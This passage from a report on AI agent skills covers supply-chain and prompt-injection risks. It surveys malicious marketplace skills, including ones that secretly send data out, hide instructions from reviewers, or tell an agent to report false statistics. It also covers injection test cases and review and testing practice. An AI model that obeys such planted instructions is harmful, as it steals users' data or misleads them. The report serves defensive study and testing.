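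Nguyen and colleagues provide some support for this reply. Their main tests used a simple agent that could run any command inside an isolated environment. They then repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model and task the same. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some would have failed on any repeat, because models don't always respond the same way, but a drop this large suggests that the software around the model matters a good deal. On a set of especially vulnerable tasks, adding an explicit warning about planted instructions to the agent's standing instructions reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, although some models then did their real work less well.

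The reply is less reassuring when people act on what an agent writes. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that draft compliance papers from technical documents containing planted text. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time on average against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against GPT-4o and more than 83% against three small open models. Attacks that tried to override instructions outright always failed against Sonnet 5, so its average came from other kinds of attack. A false compliance paper can do serious damage even if the agent that wrote it has no tools.

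An agent's powers can also grow after someone has approved its documents. The company in the example approved its travel policy when the agent could only answer questions. By the fourth stage the agent can make payments, so an instruction planted in the policy could cost the company money, even though nobody has edited the file since its approval. A document's effect therefore depends on both the document and the agent, and a company has to reassess that effect whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

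### Three questions for sorting an item

A company can put the reply into practice by asking three questions about anything that will reach an agent. Does the agent load it as instructions? Does it come with code? Does it give the agent more access? If any answer is yes, the company should govern the item as an extension. Otherwise, it can treat the item as a document.

| Item in the expenses example | Loaded as instruction? | Brings code? | Adds access? | Govern as |
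|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel policy, opened to look up a limit | No | No | No | Document |
| The same policy, pasted into CLAUDE.md | Yes | No | No | Extension |
| Skill for checking claims | Yes | No | Only if it approves tools in advance | Extension |
| Script for reading receipts | No | Yes | Depends on where it runs | Extension |
| Payment server | Yes, through its tool description | Yes | Yes | Extension |
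| Receipt from a hotel | No | No | No | Document |

The rule works well for the policy, which changes category when someone moves it into CLAUDE.md, even though its wording stays the same. It also catches the claim-checking skill, which a reviewer looking for code would let through. This matters in practice because public collections contain many instruction-only skills with security weaknesses.

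But the rule doesn't measure how much harm an item could do. Anyone who can edit the policy could change the hotel limit from £180 to £1,800, and the agent would approve far larger claims without any prompt injection. Document governance is still the right process for preventing this, since the fault is a wrong fact, but the company now needs stricter controls on editing and approval than it did when a clerk checked every claim.

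The rule fails for the receipt. All three answers are no, as they are for the policy, but a stranger wrote the receipt, nobody in the company has approved it, and hundreds more may arrive each week. Neither an annual review nor a security review before installation would help. A fourth question, about who can write or change the text, would distinguish the receipt from the policy. For text from strangers, the NCSC article repeats a principle from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: an agent's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is reading. A hotel has no right to make payments from the company's account, so the agent shouldn't be able to make one while it reads the hotel's receipt.

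### What evidence would settle the dispute

The disagreement is partly about whether it matters how an agent loads a text. Researchers could test this by planting the same instruction in a retrieved policy, an AGENTS.md file, a skill and a tool description, while keeping the model, task and tools fixed. If the agent followed the instruction equally often in all four places, the first of the three questions would be useless, and a company would have no reason to guard AGENTS.md more closely than its travel policy.

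Existing results suggest that how an agent loads text matters. Forever Security's instruction file worked on Codex in more than 90% of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that came through ordinary project material. Of those that had succeeded against their simpler agent, 16% also worked against Codex CLI with GPT-5.4. However, the attacks and test conditions differed too much for a direct comparison.

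A second experiment could keep the planted text fixed and vary the agent's tools, to measure how much harm remains when the agent can only produce text. Incident records would also help if organisations noted whether the harmful text came from an approved document, a stranger's message or an extension. There would be little reason to delay every price list for a security review if approved documents were rarely the source, but if they were a common source, the checks that now apply to skills would have to cover the document library too.

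## What has been found in public skill collections

Both sides of that dispute accept that extensions need security checks. Most of the evidence comes from public marketplaces, where researchers and security companies have scanned thousands of skills. The share they report as dangerous ranges from 0.16% to more than a third, mostly because each team counted different things.

### Malicious, careless and powerful skills

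Suppose the finance team looks on a marketplace for a skill that reads receipts instead of writing its own. One skill reads them correctly but also sends a copy to the skill's author, so it is malicious. Another does only what its description says, but it is careless because it installs the newest version of an outside image library every time it runs. If a criminal took over that library, the skill would bring the criminal's code onto the company's computers. A third skill reads receipts and also pays the claims. It may be neither malicious nor careless, but it is powerful because its access would be dangerous if something went wrong.

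A company should block malicious skills, have someone repair carelessly written ones, and limit what powerful ones can reach. Counting each kind is hard because the same line of code can appear in all three. A backup skill and a skill that steals data both read files and send them to another computer. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to know what the author intended and what the user agreed to.

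### How a quarter of skills came to count as vulnerable

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, published the first large survey. In December 2025, two months after Anthropic introduced skills, they collected 42,447 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that list skills from public code repositories without requiring a security review. They removed duplicates and skills that were very short, not in English or since deleted by their authors, which left 31,132.

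The researchers searched these skills for 14 patterns in four groups: instructions that manipulate the agent, ways of sending data out, access beyond what the task needs, and dependence on outside code that could change. They used fixed rules and ready-made classifiers to pick out candidates, then used a language model to assess each one. They found at least one of the patterns in 8,126 skills, or 26.1%.

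The paper calls all of these vulnerabilities, using the word more broadly than usual. A vulnerability is normally a fault that an attacker could exploit, but here the term also covers deliberate malware and functions that could do harm whatever their author intended, because the detector could not reliably tell them apart. About half of the flagged skills (12.8% of the whole sample) had only low-severity patterns, such as not specifying which version of a software package to install. Another 8.1% of the sample had medium-severity patterns, such as sending data to an outside address, which might be theft or normal use of an online service.

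The remaining 5.2% had high-severity patterns, such as hidden instructions or code that collects passwords. The abstract describes these as "strongly suggesting malicious intent", but the paper's evidence is weaker. When the researchers examined the 87 highest-risk skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in 23. The other 64 behaved dangerously, but their developers could have been careless or dishonest.

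To measure the detector's accuracy, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand and judged that 63 contained at least one of the patterns. The detector flagged 60 skills, and 52 of those were among the 63. Its *precision*, the share of its warnings that were correct, was therefore 86.7% (52 of 60), and its *recall*, the share of the vulnerable skills that it found, was 82.5% (52 of 63). The false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, so the overall rate is probably about right, and the paper puts the true figure between 23% and 30%. Precision and recall here measure only how well the detector agreed with people about whether a pattern was present, not whether a flagged skill would harm anyone. The two researchers disagreed about 34 of the 200 skills before they discussed them.

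Legitimate skills with powerful functions can inflate the count. The detector flagged 67.4% of security testing skills, more than in any other category. These skills look for exposed passwords and sensitive files, so they contain the same code as tools for stealing them. After reviewing 60 of the flagged skills by hand, Liu and colleagues concluded that about two-thirds were behaving as legitimate tools do, and they cut their estimate for the category to 21.4%. They made no similar correction for system administration skills, which also need wide access and had a rate of 54.5% in the same sample.

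The detector flagged 40.6% of skills that came with scripts and 24.2% of instruction-only skills. The odds of being flagged (the number of flagged skills for each one that passed) were 2.12 times as high for skills with scripts. The rate was about 1.7 times as high, so the abstract's claim that these skills were more than twice as likely to be vulnerable is wrong. Skills longer than 500 lines also had about twice the odds, and the paper did not estimate how much of the effect of scripts came from size.

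However, instruction-only skills were so much more common that they made up roughly 6,700 of the 8,126 flagged skills. A company that reviewed only skills with scripts would have missed about four out of five flagged skills.

Some signs that people use to choose software were poor guides to a skill's security. Skills updated in the previous 90 days were no less likely to be vulnerable than those that had not been. Popularity was a slightly better guide. In repositories starred by more than 100 users, 35.2% of skills were vulnerable, compared with 46.1% in the rest.

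### From 98,380 skills to 157

In a follow-up study, *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, an overlapping team (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked more narrowly at how many skills actually attack their users. In January 2026, they collected 98,380 skills from the same two sites and narrowed them down in stages.

The team first used *static analysis*, which inspects files without running them, and flagged 4,287 skills. They then ran each of these in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded which files it opened and where it sent data. In 762 of the skills, they found at least one warning sign, such as a fake password leaving the container. Two researchers separately reviewed all 762 and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both judged that its author had intended harm.

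| Stage | Skills | Share of previous stage | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | | 100% |
| Flagged by static analysis | 4,287 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Showed a warning sign when run | 762 | 17.8% | 0.77% |
| Confirmed as malicious | 157 | 20.6% | 0.16% |

About one skill in 627 was confirmed as malicious, compared with one in 27 of those that static analysis had flagged. Even among those that had shown a warning sign when run, four out of five were not confirmed. Most of the unconfirmed skills were harmless tools, such as password managers, that do sensitive things for good reasons.

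The count of 157 malicious skills is a minimum, because each test lasted at most 60 seconds and would have missed a skill that waited for a particular date or command. The researchers also examined 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills that they hadn't confirmed as malicious, and found that 1.9% were real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If that share holds for all 4,130, about 78 more skills were malicious, which would raise the overall rate to 0.24%. But 93.2% of the 413 contained triggers that had not gone off during the test, and the study doesn't establish how many of these were harmful. If all of them were, the overall rate would be about 4%. The true rate could be anywhere between 0.24% and 4%, not counting any malicious skills that static analysis overlooked.

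A single actor produced 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Each imitated a different brand, but all shared 26 identical lines, including a promise never to transmit the user's credentials. A rate per skill is a poor measure of how many people are attacking a marketplace, because one actor with a template can more than double it, as happened here.

Other cases were closer to the expenses example. One email skill told the agent to copy messages to an attacker's address and not to tell the user. Another was a near-exact clone of a legitimate presentation skill, with three added lines that had the agent run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to an outside server. Someone who read only the clone could easily have taken the added lines for a normal feature, though comparing it with the original would have revealed them at once.

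Liu and colleagues reported all 157 skills to the sites, which removed 147 of them within 30 days. The paper presents the removals as independent confirmation. They offer some support, but a site may well remove anything security researchers report, even without checking it.

### Counting malware on ClawHub

The worst known outbreak was on another site, ClawHub. It is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular in early 2026. According to Snyk (2026), a company that sells security tools to developers, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, and nobody reviewed the skills.

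On 2 February, VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files for malware, reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills in *From Automation to Infection* (2026). One account had published more than 300 malicious skills, under names such as "Yahoo Finance" and "Google Workspace", according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*.

Koi Security, another security company, reported at about the same time that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had audited on ClawHub were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Later in February, it raised the total to 824. By then ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the number of malicious skills had more than doubled while their share had fallen from about 12% to 8%. These counts probably overlap with VirusTotal's, so adding them together would count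 some skills twice.

Snyk's researchers scanned ClawHub in the same week and confirmed far fewer malicious skills. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, analysed 3,984 skills, which included everything in a historical copy of ClawHub and the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. They confirmed that 76 (1.9%) were malicious, a quarter of the number a single account had published. The team reports that it did not have time to check everything its scanner had flagged, so the count depends on how much it checked as well as how much malware there was.

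The scanner also found at least one critical issue in 534 skills (13.4%) and an issue of some severity in 1,467 (36.8%). The second figure is the source of the claim that over a third of skills are insecure, but it includes many that are merely powerful. One of the scanner's nine categories covers skills with direct access to money, which the report says are "not inherently malicious". A well-made skill that let an agent pay expense claims would be counted there. Another covers skills that fetch material from the web, which accounted for 17.7% of ClawHub. These skills expose the agent to prompt injection, but fetching web pages is often their whole purpose.

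Snyk's announcement blurred these distinctions. Its headline gave "1467 Malicious Payloads", about 19 times the 76 in the technical report. The headline also put prompt injection in 36% of skills, though the report's detector flagged 2.6% of ClawHub skills. According to the announcement, 10.9% of ClawHub skills contained hard-coded passwords or keys, but the report lists only 34 such skills, less than 1%.

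Other companies have also published totals. Xcitium's *OpenClaw's Top Skill* (2026) put the number of affected packages at 1,184 in late February. In November, Pogorelec's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) covered a report by the security company Acronis. The later total of over 575 is lower than the earlier ones, so the totals are better read as counts of separate collections of malware, each limited by where the company looked and what it could recognise.

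### Malicious skills without malicious code

A more recent count is the strongest evidence that instruction-only skills need the same controls as software. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted to the service. VirusTotal classed 6,637 of them as malicious, and 62% of those contained no malicious code but attacked through plain-language instructions for the agent to carry out.

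One of these skills, which looks up World Health Organization statistics, told the agent to report that Nigeria had no malaria, whatever the data showed. The skill stole nothing and ran no malware, so a conventional virus scanner would not have flagged it. The resulting harm would be the same kind that an outdated policy causes, but intentional.

Snyk's results look very different at first, because its scanner found malicious code patterns in all 76 of its confirmed cases. Differing definitions probably explain part of the gap. Several of Snyk's examples are commands written in SKILL.md for the agent to run, which a study could count as either code or instructions. The follow-up study by Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by recording where each weakness was. Of the 632 weaknesses in its 157 malicious skills, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in script files. A reviewer who opened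 only the scripts would therefore miss most of the weaknesses, whether they are classed as code or instructions.

In the same data, VirusTotal found that only 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills (1.4%) hid the instruction from someone reading the file normally. They used long runs of blank lines, comments that don't appear on a formatted page, or invisible characters. In most of the others, a reviewer could see the instruction, although its author had often made it look routine.

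### Why the published rates differ so much

The antivirus company ESET (2026) analysed the largest sample, 900,000 skills, between March and May 2026. It found about 25,000 suspicious skills and more than 3,000 malicious ones. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the malicious total was about 600 at the start of that period. But marketplaces were growing quickly, so the increase doesn't show that the average skill had become more dangerous.

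| Source | Sample | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub | Any issue, including powerful functions | 36.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, first survey | 31,132 skills from two sites | Any of 14 risky patterns | 26.1% |
| VirusTotal | 35,878 skills submitted for checking | Classed as malicious | 18.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, first survey | As above | High-severity patterns | 5.2% |
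| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | As above | Malice confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| ESET | 900,000 skills from popular sites | Classed as malicious | 0.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, follow-up | 98,380 skills from two sites | Malice seen in tests and confirmed by hand | 0.16% |

The two studies by Liu's teams best show how much the definition matters, because they used the same sites a month apart. The rate fell from 26.1% to 0.16%, a factor of about 160, because the second study counted attacks instead of risky patterns. The sites had grown in the meantime, but a month of new skills can't explain a change that large.

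The sample also affects these figures, especially VirusTotal's 18.5%. People tend to submit files they already have doubts about, so malicious skills are likely to be over-represented. But The Decoder reports that ClawHub also began sending VirusTotal every skill published there after the February attacks. The 18.5% describes this mixture of submissions, not the share of malicious skills on any marketplace. Some of the malicious skills were also demonstrations with harmless payloads. One listed Snyk's research group as its author, and its payload only opened the calculator.

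The figures depend partly on how each survey counts copies. Snyk counted a malicious skill again each time someone republished it under a new name, which raises its total. The first survey by Liu and colleagues removed identical copies, which would reduce the effect of anyone who uploaded the same file many times.

Nearly all these organisations sell security products or services, and both academic studies have the same lead author, who works for the security company Quantstamp. This commercial interest is a reason for caution, but it doesn't predict the rates very well. ESET would gain from alarming its customers, yet it published one of the lowest rates in the table. The interest is easier to see in the choice of headline figure, as when Snyk led with 36.8% although it also had a figure of 1.9%.

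The two largest samples are the most useful for estimating deliberate malice, and they suggest that well below 1% of skills in broad public listings are malicious. The rate on ClawHub in February 2026 was much higher. Careless code is far more common than malice, but the 26.1% figure can't be used to estimate its rate because it also includes some malware and many legitimate functions.

### What the counts leave out

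The number of malicious skills is a poor measure of how many people they hurt. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that one family of malicious skills had reached 1.7 million downloads, according to the security company Zenity. Attackers had cloned ordinary skills and added the harmful code later, so some of those downloads may have been of a harmless version. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues also warn in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* that attackers can inflate download numbers. None of these surveys counted stolen accounts, lost money or affected companies.

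In December 2025, researchers at the network security company Cato Networks showed what a single skill could do by building one that claimed to make animated images. According to Liu and colleagues, it silently downloaded and ran MedusaLocker, which is real ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment). The user's consent failed as a safeguard because one approval let the skill read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. The experiment shows that the attack was possible at the time, but because the researchers built the skill themselves, it isn't evidence of how often criminals do this.

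The rates also count every listed skill equally, however many people use it. Snyk found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. If most people install only well-known skills, the average installation is safer than the average listing. But the 1.7 million downloads show that a malicious skill can become popular, and up to 9% of the same 100 skills had lesser weaknesses.

Researchers have studied tools and plugins less than skills. The follow-up study left out MCP servers. Liu and colleagues cite early research that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of MCP servers and signs of *tool poisoning*, meaning harmful instructions in a tool's description, in 5.5%. A plugin could be dangerous even if scans of its individual parts found nothing wrong, but none of the surveys tested for this.

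Nobody has published comparable rates for skills inside companies, which is the largest gap in the evidence for an organisation. The follow-up study excluded private repositories and skills that companies distribute to their own staff. Deliberate malware is probably rarer in an internal catalogue, because the company can identify who wrote each skill. Careless code may be just as common, because the same sort of busy developer who leaves a package version unspecified in a public skill also writes the finance team's script for reading receipts. Powerful functions are probably more common, because companies build internal skills to work with payroll, customer records and payments. A company that judges its own risk by the public malware rate could therefore overlook the risks from careless code and powerful functions.

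## Reviewing and testing an extension before use

A script that a finance team writes to read receipts could misread amounts or open files it doesn't need, even though nobody has reason to suspect its author of malice. Surveys of public skills won't cover it. One view is that the company should treat it like any other new software, so someone other than the author should review it and the team should test it before anyone relies on it.

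### What a reviewer looks for

Anthropic takes this view in its guide for companies that deploy skills, which lists seven risk indicators and rates each one. The last column of the table applies them to the expenses example.

| What the reviewer finds | Concern | In the expenses example |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | High | The receipt reader |
| Instructions to ignore safety rules, hide actions or behave differently in certain cases | High | There should be none |
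| References to MCP tools | High | The payment tool |
| Web addresses, or code that contacts them | High | None, if receipts stay on the company's computers |
| Passwords or keys in the files | High | The payment system's password belongs in a separate store |
| Access to files outside the skill's folder | Medium | Opening receipts and the travel policy |
| Instructions to use commands, files or other tools | Medium | Drafting and sending replies |

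A rating helps the reviewer decide where to look, not whether to approve the skill. The receipt script would get a high rating even if it were flawless, because scripts run with full access to their environment. Anthropic doesn't specify what a high rating should lead to, such as a second reviewer or a longer trial, so each company has to decide for itself.

The guide's checklist applies to skills from colleagues as well as from strangers. The reviewer reads every file in the folder, runs any scripts in an isolated environment, and compares their behavior with the skill's description. The reviewer also lists every command and tool the skill uses and considers them together, because a skill that reads files and contacts a website can send the files out, even though each action is ordinary on its own. Data can also leave through the agent's reply, which a search for web addresses would miss.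 Every update also needs a full security review.

Such a review depends on the reviewer's judgement, and even the security researchers who labelled skills for the first marketplace survey sometimes disagreed. The checklist covers only security, so someone from finance still has to check the skill's rules and limits.

### Five things to test

Anthropic would also require tests of five things before a skill goes into use. The skill should trigger only when it's relevant, so the expenses skill should load for a travel claim and not for a supplier's invoice. It should work in isolation, which it can't do if it refers to a file missing from its folder. It should coexist with other skills without making them worse. The agent should follow the skill's instructions, including all four steps, and the output should be correct and useful.

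It is easy to neglect testing a new skill alongside existing ones, because the faults it causes appear in somebody else's skill. *SkillSeam* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced precise statements of when to use each skill with bland descriptions. Conflicts between skills rose from 3 to 30 of 32 tasks, and the average amount of skill text in the context nearly quadrupled. Accuracy fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so a team that counted only correct answers would hardly have noticed. Descriptions can also claim more than the skill delivers. *Skill++* (2026) reports an audit of 85 newly added skills chosen by a basic selection method, 18 of which had this problem. For example, the description of one chart-making skill included animation, but the skill never explained it.

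A skill may affect an agent that never opens it, because its description is always in the context. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, compared agents on office tasks with and without skills. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly calculated an average customs duty of 37.7% without skills. With any of three skill collections installed, it answered 38.8% without opening any of the skills. Tank and Nama attribute the change to the words "revised" and "customs" in two of the descriptions. They ran each condition only once, but the same error is unlikely to have occurred with all three collections by chance. In their data, such influence helped more often than it harmed. They recommend testing with no skills, with descriptions alone, and with complete skills.

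### An evaluation suite for the expenses example

Anthropic asks authors to submit three to five representative queries with each skill, covering requests that should trigger it, requests that should not, and ambiguous ones. Those queries would leave out some of the most expensive failures in the expenses example. A first suite for the skill, its script and the payment tool might have six cases:

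| Case | What the tester supplies | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Should trigger | "Back from Leeds, the hotel was £195, how do I get my money?" | The skill loads, and the agent marks the room as £15 over the limit |
| Should not trigger | A supplier's invoice for a hotel conference room | The skill doesn't load |
| Ambiguous | "A client paid for dinner and I owe her half" | The agent checks the policy or asks a question, but pays nothing |
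| Faulty receipt | A photograph with the total cut off | The agent asks for a better copy and doesn't guess |
| Hostile receipt | A genuine £40 taxi receipt with an added line that asks for payment to another account | The agent assesses the £40 and ignores the line |
| Failed payment call | A test server that pays £60 but never confirms it | The server records one payment, and the agent reports that it has no confirmation |

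According to Agent Skills' *Optimizing descriptions*, the most useful positive cases are those whose link to the skill isn't obvious, and the most useful negative ones are near misses. The first message is a good positive case because it never mentions a claim or an expense. The conference room message is a near miss because it involves a hotel and a bill, whereas a question about the weather would be too unrelated to test the description.

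The hostile receipt follows the practice of Apache Magpie, a project whose skills help maintain open-source software. Its *Eval-driven development* requires at least one prompt-injection case for every step that reads outside content, and suggests starting with a blunt attack and then adding subtler ones. It also warns against suites in which every case has the same right answer. If all the test claims broke the policy, a faulty skill that rejected everything would pass every test.

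*Skill Coverage* (2026) points out that an agent can finish a task while using only part of its skill, so even a sensible-looking test suite can leave the rest untested. None of the six cases involves a claim above £1,000, so they would all pass even if the agent never referred a claim to a manager. The team should go through the skill line by line and add a case for each rule, including one claim at exactly £1,000 and another just above it.

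### Different tests for scripts, tools and agents

A *unit test* runs the receipt script without the agent's model. The tester supplies the German receipt for 1.250,00 euros and checks that the script returns 1,250 rather than 1.25. Unless the script itself calls a language model, it should give the same result every time, so one run per receipt is enough.

A *contract test* checks that a tool and the software that calls it agree on the tool's inputs and outputs. The payment server should reject a negative amount, a claim number that doesn't exist, and a request from someone without authority to pay. If it receives the same claim number twice, it should treat the second request as a repeat, not a new payment. The team can run these tests against a copy of the payment system and should rerun them whenever the server changes.

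Tests need to be run repeatedly because the agent may respond differently to the same request. In *Unit Tests for AI Agent Skills*, the developer mgechev (2026) distinguishes between succeeding at least once in five runs and succeeding in all five. An agent that succeeds 79% of the time will almost certainly get at least one of five runs right, but it will get all five right only about 30% of the time. An employee who submits one claim gets only one run, so a success in one of five test runs doesn't mean theirs will succeed.

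Testers disagree about whether to check only the result or also the steps that led to it. mgechev recommends grading outcomes, because agents often find good solutions that the tester did not foresee. Vo, Doshi and Sheinin (2026), in *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills*, give the strongest evidence for checking the steps as well. They tested two IBM skills that divide revenue and costs among nine business applications. The final figures were right in 175 of 240 runs, but in 162 of those 175 the agent broke at least one rule for how it should work. The faults they describe include requesting data with the wrong scope and skipping a required check of saved data.

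A single failed check was enough for a run to count toward that 93%, the two suites contained 104 and 80 checks, and the paper does not treat all failures as equally serious. The figure is therefore not a rate of dangerous runs. A sensible compromise is to check a step only if skipping it would matter even when the result is right. For a draft reply to an employee, checking the outcome is enough. For a payment, the test must also check that the agent had the manager's approval first, because the employee's bank balance can't show that. The testing program *skill-lens* covers a similar case, in which an agent grants a refund without looking up the order. It catches this by giving the agent mock tools that only record each call.

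The grading can also be wrong. Agent Skills' *Evaluating skills* recommends scripts for mechanical checks, such as whether a total is correct, and a model or a person for the rest. Vo and colleagues reviewed 60 of their model's verdicts and agreed with 57. Scripts can be less accurate. Tank and Nama re-examined 663 failed spreadsheet tasks in which the agent had written a formula, and found that 226 of the formulas were correct but had been marked wrong because the grading program couldn't calculate some modern Excel functions. Someone should therefore read a sample of failures before rewriting a skill because of them.

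### What a few successful tests can prove

Suppose that an agent fails on a fraction *p* of requests. The probability that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true rate were any higher, a perfect result would have less than a 5% chance of happening.

| Tests, all passed | Failure rate that the tests can't rule out |
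|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the company handles 400 claims a month, five tests with no failures can't rule out 180 wrong decisions a month, and 59 tests with no failures can't rule out 20, or 5% of claims. If one test fails, the team needs 93 runs in total, with no second failure, to reach the same 5% bound.

Anthropic's minimum of three to five queries is therefore enough to find only frequent failures. Five tests have a 97% chance of exposing a skill that fails half the time, but only a 41% chance if it fails a tenth of the time. Each behavior gets even fewer tests, because the queries cover different kinds of request. If only two of the five should trigger the skill, the team has two tests of whether it loads when needed.

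Agent Skills recommends about 20 queries to test triggering alone, each run three times. Three runs of the same query aren't independent tests of the requests that employees might make, so 60 successful runs may be closer to 20 tests, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 14% rather than 5%. Agent Skills also suggests passing a query if the skill loads in more than half of its runs. A skill could fail to load a third of the time and still pass every query. That may be acceptable for a skill that draws charts, but not for one that sends large claims to a manager.

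The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real requests. It does not cover an attacker, who will look for the one receipt that works and send it repeatedly.

When ordinary software can prevent a rare but expensive failure, using it is better than testing the agent hundreds of times. For example, the payment server can reject a second payment for the same claim, whatever the agent requests. A few contract tests of that rule are better evidence against double payment than 299 runs in which the agent did not pay twice.

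### Whether skills improve results

A skill can pass its tests and add nothing if the agent would have passed them without it, so Agent Skills recommends running each case both ways. Researchers did this on a large scale in 2026 and got very different results.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks in eight fields, including science, finance and office work. Across 18 combinations of model and client, skills selected for the tasks raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The skills helped every combination but worsened results on 13 tasks. In some of these, the skill prescribed a heavier method than the task needed. Exhaustive skills raised the pass rate by 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 20 for short and standard-length ones. Agents that first wrote their own skills did 8 to 12 points worse than agents with no skills.

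Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, found almost no benefit from 98 public programming skills. They tested each skill on ten tasks derived from it, using four combinations of model and client. The average pass rate was 76.6% without the skills and 76.9% with them. They classed four skills as helpful, two as harmful and 92 as having no significant effect. Some of the six effects may not be real, since 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold could produce about five such results by chance. One skill raised its pass rate by 17.7 points and another lowered it by 17.0. These two effects, the largest, are less likely to be due to chance because each went in the same direction in all four combinations.

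In one of the failures, the task instructions specified where to save four files, but a template in the skill named a different folder. The agent followed the template and failed 14 of 16 checks, although it had passed all 16 without the skill.

Task choice probably explains much of the difference between the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raises their average gain. Han and colleagues studied only programming, where models already know most common methods. In SkillsBench, too, skills raised scores much less in software engineering (11.6 points) than in natural science (28.8). A skill that sets out the company's own claims procedure should help more than one that explains a well-known programming library, because the model can't have learned the procedure in training.

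Newer models can still benefit from skills. In *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026), which covers physical tasks, skills raised success by 52 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20 for Claude Opus 5 and 19 for Kimi K3. These gains are weak evidence about office work, but they suggest that better models have not made skills unnecessary in general. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that some SkillsBench tasks changed between versions, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable.

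Benchmarks that hand the agent the right skill also make its work easier than in practice. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit remains when the agent has to choose. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 55.4% of the time when told to load every relevant SkillsBench skill, 51.2% when it chose for itself, and 43.5% when the researchers added distracting skills. When it had to search a collection of 34,198 public skills that didn't include the right ones, it passed 38.4% of the time, only three points better than with no skills. Two other models did slightly worse in that setting than with no skills. These results favour a small catalogue of relevant skills over access to a whole marketplace. Anthropic similarly advises companies to stop adding skills once tests show that the agent is choosing less well.

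An average can also hide new failures. Across 18 comparisons, Tank and Nama counted 553 cases in which skills turned a failure into a success and 324 in which they did the opposite. Some of these changes will be random, because each condition ran only once per task. A finance team still needs both counts, because a skill that fixes ten kinds of claim and breaks six is worse than one that fixes four and breaks none, even though the net improvement is the same.

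### Testing again after a change

A passed test applies to one version of the skill, running on one model in one client. OpenAI's guide *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* (Kundel and Chua, 2026) describes how an edit that seems to improve a skill can cause a *regression*, where something that used to work stops working. For example, the skill may no longer trigger, or the agent may skip a required step.

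Small edits can greatly change an agent's behaviour. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced the histories of 3,159 public skills and found that 55% of revisions changed a rule or procedure. They then gave 16 open models requests to which a newly added rule applied, and the new version of the skill raised compliance in single answers by an average of 41 percentage points. Four agents that had to decide for themselves whether to open the skill kept only about half of the gain in carrying out the required action. If the finance team adds a rule about alcohol, it therefore needs to test whether the agent applies the rule and whether the old cases still pass.

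Changing the model or client can affect a skill's results as much as editing the skill. Han and colleagues ran the same model in Codex and Claude Code, and for 40 of the 98 skills the measured effect switched between positive and negative. Most of these effects were small and could be noise, but they give no reason to assume that a result in one client will hold in another. Anthropic tells companies to test each skill with every model they use and to rerun the full suite before adopting a new version.

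These tests cost money. Running the six expenses cases ten times each, with and without the skill, takes 120 runs for every model. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (2026) calls a paired re-evaluation "the honest answer" when the model changes, but an expensive one. For skills that help agents work with images, it proposes a cheaper method that gives the new model the evidence the old one collected, then uses a limited number of fresh runs to correct the estimate. The fresh runs are necessary because the new model might have collected different evidence.

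Teams can also make tests less fragile. A *snapshot test* compares new output with a saved earlier copy, but *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) reports that such tests depend on surface wording. A reply that says "£15 above the limit" instead of "£15 over" would fail even though the meaning is the same, so it is better to test for the £15. Apache Magpie's rule is to add a test case for every bug before fixing it, which helps the suite improve with use.

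Retesting can also show when to retire a skill. If a new model passes all the test cases without the skill, it may no longer need the skill's instructions. This is more likely for a skill that teaches a general technique, such as filling in PDF forms, than for one that records how a particular company handles expenses.

### The objection that full review deters experts

Most skill authors are subject experts rather than engineers, according to Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*. A head of travel, for example, knows how to check a claim but may never have written a software test. If approval for a one-page skill takes three weeks, she may keep it on her own laptop or paste the same text into every chat, where nobody will review it. There seem to be no published figures on how often this happens.

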